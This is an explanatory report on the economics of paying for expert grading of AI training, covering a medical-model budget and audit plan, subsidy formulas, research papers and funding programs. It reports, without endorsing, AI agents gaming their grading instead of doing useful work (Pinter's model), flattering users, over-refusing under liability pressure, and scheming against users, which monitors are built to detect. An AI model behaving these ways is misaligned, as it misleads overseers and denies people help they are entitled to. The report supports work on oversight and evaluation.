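| Physicians review high-stakes training answers | 1,500 | $15,000 |
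| Reserve for problems the audits find | up to 856 | $8,560 |

Physicians grade 3,100 answers, which uses 62% of the budget, or 79% if the laboratory also spends the reserve on physicians. Those 3,100 grades would last only six steps if the laboratory used them as training rewards. Physicians also work too slowly to grade answers between steps, so the laboratory trains in stages and uses their reviews to correct the rubrics and the judge's instructions before the next stage. The high-stakes reviews cover subjects such as emergencies and drug doses, regardless of how confident the judge is.

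The audits take place before training and after each third of it. Each time, the model answers 5,000 new questions, the judge grades all the answers, and physicians regrade a random 400. This measures the share of acceptable answers to within about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 using the physicians' grades alone. Under the double-sampling rule, the judge should grade nearly 17,000 answers per audit, but that would narrow the margin only to 3.0 points, and good new questions are hard to find.

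If the correlation in the first audit is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the margin widens to about 4.5 points. More importantly, the judge is then a poor source of rewards, and the laboratory should spend the reserve on improving the rubrics before it starts training. If a later audit shows that the judge has started to give higher grades than the physicians, the laboratory should stop training and return to the last version that passed. The random sample is most important for detecting this, because it includes answers the judge graded with high confidence.

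If judge prices fall 13-fold in a year and last year's judges are still good enough, the automatic grades in this plan will cost about $800 instead of $10,440. The difference would pay for about 960 more physician reviews.

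## Subsidies for grading that laboratories underfund

The plan for the medical model assumed a budget of $50,000. A laboratory sets such a budget by what better answers are worth to it, but other people often benefit too. For example, when a chatbot doesn't flatter a user who is in a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel benefits but pays the developer nothing.

Public subsidies for grading make sense when part of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the laboratory, or when one grader could serve every laboratory but none will pay to build it. A high price alone doesn't justify them.

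### How large the subsidy should be

Let s be the share of the benefit that the laboratory captures. The laboratory buys grades until the next one is worth only what it costs the laboratory:

s × benefit of the next grade = price the laboratory pays

The best number for society counts the whole benefit:

benefit of the next grade = full price

Both conditions hold at the same number of grades if the laboratory pays s times the full price. A funder has to cover the remaining share, 1 − s.

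Suppose the laboratory captures half the value of each grade (s = 0.5), an expert grade costs $10, and returns are logarithmic, so that once the laboratory has bought n grades, the next is worth $1 million ÷ n to society. Without a subsidy, the laboratory stops at 50,000 grades, when the next one is worth $20 to society but only $10 to the laboratory. The best number for society is 100,000, where the next grade is worth the $10 it costs. If a funder pays $5 toward each grade, the laboratory buys 100,000. The extra 50,000 grades cost $500,000 and bring about $693,000 in benefits, for a net gain of about $193,000.

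In the earlier example, the task is worth four times as much to society as to the laboratory, so s is 0.25 and the right subsidy is 75%.

The weakness of this subsidy is that s is hard to measure. If a funder assumes s is 0.5 when it is actually 0.8, the laboratory buys 60% too many grades. In the $10 example, that mistake wastes about $130,000, while offering no subsidy would have lost only $23,000. A funder who is unsure of s should start with a subsidy below its best guess of the right amount.

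Discounts also work poorly for a grader that everyone could share, and the funder does better to pay for one and publish it. Say a set of medical rubrics costs $500,000 to write and is worth $200,000 to each of five laboratories. None will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $1 million. Each captures a fifth of the benefit, so the formula gives a discount of 80%. But if all five took the discount and wrote their own rubrics, the total cost would be $2.5 million, compared with $500,000 for one published set. A private seller could also write one set and sell it five times, but laboratories often pay extra for exclusive use, and any price shuts out some small developers even though another copy costs nothing.

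*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. In its model, a private producer captures only a fraction of a benchmark's social value, so it stops investing in the benchmark's quality too early. The paper's evidence that expert evaluators are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would gain from public spending on them.

### What AI can do and what people can check

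Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking AI's work. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and knowledge, so doubling both cuts the cost to a quarter. The cost of checking the result is

expert's wage × delay before mistakes appear ÷ expert's experience

The full delay before the outcome is known counts toward the cost of grading, because someone is responsible for the result until then. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. Experience makes checking faster but raises the wage. If an expert has four times a novice's experience and therefore checks four times as fast, but earns six times as much, the expert's check costs 50% more.

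In the model, AI takes over a task when automation costs less than a person's wage, and people check the result when checking costs less than it is worth to them. The measurability gap is

share of tasks AI can do affordably − share of tasks people can check affordably

Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because computing gets cheaper and people's time doesn't. Firms then deploy AI without checking it, keep the savings, and leave others to bear part of the harm.

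The gap between the number of tasks AI can do and the number people can check can understate the danger, because people may be able to check some tasks that AI can't do. Suppose AI can do seven out of ten tasks and people can check five, so the gap is two. If AI can do only four of the five checkable tasks, it can do three tasks that people can't check.

The theory is mainly about work AI does on the job, where someone has to pay for each check. A grade in training can improve millions of later answers, so an hour of an expert's time has a much larger effect in training. But the theory also suggests that expert grades could become more expensive. If firms use AI in place of junior staff, fewer people get the practice they need to become experts.

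Catalini and colleagues would require companies that deploy highly autonomous agents to carry liability insurance or hold capital in proportion to the possible harm. Suppose a check costs $150 and is worth $100 to the firm, so the firm skips it. If skipping it would also expose the firm to $60 in expected damages, the check is worth $160 and the firm pays for it. A subsidy of more than $50 would have the same effect. Catalini and colleagues doubt that private insurers could cover the largest risks, and say that insurers would first need standard incident reports and records of what agents did.

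They also want governments to fund things that many firms could share, such as certified datasets, open audit formats, and registries of how past decisions turned out. The registries could help with work whose quality shows only after years, because buying more opinions today does little for such work. A "white hat" subsidy would pay independent experts to keep testing widely used systems and publish what they find.

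### How far market prices correct the problem

A firm loses money when its AI games a test instead of doing the job, so the market may restrain some of this behavior without a subsidy. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, works out when it does. Each firm in his model gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and gaming. The agent maximizes

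expected share of profit the firm keeps × profit + reward from gaming

When agents across the economy divert computing to gaming the grading, less AI is left for useful work. Because workers and AI complement each other, firms then want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labor and scarcer AI make the next unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since each agent cares partly about profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would.

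But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. The loss reduces profits but not the reward from gaming, so agents that expect it divert more. With one set of parameters, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which agents divert about 3% of capacity and one in which they divert about 87%.

Pinter then lets firms pay for better checks, such as hidden tests that are harder to game. Firms don't always buy too few. When every firm checks more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. A small cut in checking across all firms would raise welfare if there were no risk of a common loss. With that risk, more checking can help or hurt. But moving a little money from AI capacity to checking raises welfare, because agents divert less and a common loss becomes less likely.

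For a funder, this is a reason to pay for grading with a charge on computing capacity rather than use a subsidy alone. The charge could still lower welfare, depending on which industry it applies to. In Pinter's example with two industries, a charge on one raised welfare, but a charge on the other lowered it because that industry's growth had been drawing AI in the first industry back to useful work. The same charge on both raised welfare.

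Neither paper tests its theory on data from firms or laboratories. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their cost curves, and Pinter asked four LLMs for plausible parameter values. The LLMs' 12 central assessments imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, but he notes that low diversion is largely an input to the exercise. In two of the 36 scenarios the LLMs supplied, the probabilities of a common loss were about 68% and 83%.

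Whether a subsidy works depends on how many more grades a laboratory would buy at a lower price, which neither paper measures. A funder could find out by offering a 50% discount to a random half of 100 training teams that each spend $50,000 on expert grades. The discount would cost the funder $1.25 million if those teams bought the same number of grades as before, and $2.5 million if they bought twice as many.

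### Five ways to pay for better grading

| Instrument | What it changes | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for expert grades | The price of each further grade | Experts can judge the work, but their time is expensive |
| Open rubrics and reward models | The fixed cost of a grader, paid once for everyone | Many developers need the same standard |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | The reward for inventing a grader | Nobody yet knows how to build one |
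| Required outside audits | What customers and rivals can see | Customers can't judge quality themselves |
| Liability | The laboratory's share of the benefit, s | Victims can prove harm and trace it to the model |

Paying for expert grades is the simplest subsidy to administer, but the funder may have to pay again for each new model. An open rubric should last longer, because it describes a good answer rather than how one model tends to answer. Open judges can also lower the price of grading, as OS-Shepherd did for computer tasks. But once a grader is public, many developers will train against the same flaws, so a funder should set aside money to fix them.

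Prizes shift the risk of failure to the builder. If a grader costs $500,000 to develop and has a 20% chance of working, the prize has to be at least $2.5 million to justify the attempt. Small teams can't wait until the grader works to be paid. A purchase commitment, in which the funder promises to buy a set number of grades from any grader that qualifies, also gives the builder a first customer. Under either scheme, the test for payment should include training a model against the grader and having experts examine the result, because a grader's agreement with experts on existing answers poorly predicts how it performs in training.

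Audits cost little by comparison. Each audit in the medical plan cost about $4,050, including 400 physician reviews. Audits don't provide grades for training, but they can make those grades worth paying for, as Artificial Analysis's guessing test may have done.

AI companies largely control who audits them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that outside evaluations of leading models typically happen when the developer agrees to or pays for them, sometimes on very short deadlines. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers also decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. One person at an AI developer, interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), described companies' reluctance to draw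 attention to risks. A legal requirement for audits would help only if it also guaranteed auditors access and let them publish.

Liability requires no public spending on grading. If the laboratory's share of the benefit, s, is 0.5, and half of the outside benefit is avoided harm that courts would make the laboratory pay for, s rises to 0.75 and the right subsidy falls from 50% to 25%. But courts punish harmful answers far more readily than needless refusals, so a laboratory might train its model to refuse too often. Liability also does little to reduce flattery, because its effects are hard to prove in court.

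### What existing programs pay for

The largest of these programs with a clear link to grading is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the program received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and that new partners raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Applications have closed, and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

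The project funds research into grading methods more than grading itself. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which sets out the project's research questions, says that many of them concern scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI whose work people can't fully check. UK AISI singles out three projects. One trains a component to check another component's hypotheses, one studies the economics of incentives for AI, and one studies a more predictable training algorithm.

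UK AISI also runs a program that has little to do with grading. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 to protect infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a fund that is partly related to grading. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect agents that scheme against their users.

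Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, pays for graders directly. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offers $100 to $500 for simple training environments and $1,000 to over $5,000 for complex ones, paid only on completion. In the first two months, the program and a related residency gathered more than 400 environments and evaluations, including some for law and finance, but the company counted only about 80 reviewed implementations. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* now lists more than 2,500 environments.

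Prime Intellect wanted an alternative to the private environments that large laboratories buy, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. The company also had its own model to train, INTELLECT-3, and said at the platform's launch that it had chosen the bounties to help build it, with a focus on agents and coding. Laboratories already spend heavily in those areas, so the bounties do more to share graders with small developers than to get neglected behaviors graded.

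Snorkel AI, which sells training data, launched its $3 million Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026. Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* state that recipients get expert data and engineering help but no cash. Open Source For You reports that recipients must publish their work under permissive licenses. Projects that Snorkel AI (2026) announced in July include Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,500 professional tasks from over 300 experts, and OSWorld 2.0, with 108 long computer workflows. Another, SlopCode Bench, measures how code gets worse as an agent keeps revising its own work, a decline that ordinary tests tend to miss.

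| Program | Size | Does it fund grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Mostly research into how to grade, alongside other topics |
| UK AISI's systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | No |
| AI Safety Fund grants | Over $5 million | Partly, through monitors and agent evaluation |
| Prime Intellect's bounties | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Yes, as part of training environments |
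| Snorkel's benchmark grants | $3 million in services | Yes, mainly to measure finished models |

None of these programs pays mainly for expert grades during training, and all are small next to the market. £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Model developers paid Mercor alone that much every 12 days in the first half of 2026. The announcements mostly report numbers of applications, grants and tasks. Prime Intellect says it has trained on the environments it received, but the announcements don't show that any neglected behavior improved as a result.

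### Side effects of public money

Public graders can speed up progress in AI capabilities as well as improve neglected behavior. In *Closing the evaluation gap in agentic AI*, Chen, who leads Snorkel's grants, welcomes this faster progress and describes open benchmarks as defining the major new directions of AI development. A funder worried about faster progress should avoid skills that laboratories already pay to train, such as operating a computer, and instead fund graders for failures that harm outsiders, such as encouraging a user to mistreat someone else. Improving neglected behavior can never be fully separated from improving capabilities, because an agent that honestly reports unfinished work is also more useful.

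Subsidies can also free up money for capabilities if laboratories cut their own spending on grading. How much they cut depends on how returns diminish. The table shows the effect of a 50% subsidy when s is 0.5.

| Returns on n grades | Grades bought | Laboratory's own spending | Share of public money that replaces the laboratory's |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 4 times as many | Doubles | None |
| log n | Twice as many | Unchanged | None |
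| −1/n | 1.4 times as many | Falls by 29% | 41% |

The training studies described earlier suggest that the last two rows apply, so a funder should expect to lose up to two-fifths of its money this way. It can lose less by subsidizing only the grades beyond a laboratory's usual number. In the $10 example, that would cut the public cost from $500,000 to $250,000. But the laboratory would then have a reason to understate its usual number, so the method works best for behavior it has spent almost nothing on.

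Laboratories may also train on any test a funder publishes. That is the purpose of a training rubric, but it makes a test less useful for measurement, so a funder should publish the training material and keep the audit questions secret. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question's power to tell AI models apart is multiplied by 1 minus its exposure, so a question with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of its power. They recommend secret questions, public procedures and independent oversight. New questions also get more expensive as AI models improve, so a single grant won't keep a test useful for long.

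In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks. Keeping test questions private narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions gave more weight. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it suggests to funders that private questions still have to match what users need.

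Falling AI prices will reduce the loss from underfunding somewhat without a subsidy, but less than the price trend suggests, because a lower price doesn't change s, the share of the benefit that a laboratory captures. With logarithmic returns, a laboratory that captures half the benefit buys half the best number of grades at any price, and the loss in the $10 example stays at $193,000. With −1/n returns, a year's 13-fold drop in price reduces the loss by about 72%. Both results apply only where an LLM judge is good enough. In those cases a funder can often wait for lower prices, but where grading requires physicians, it gains nothing by waiting.
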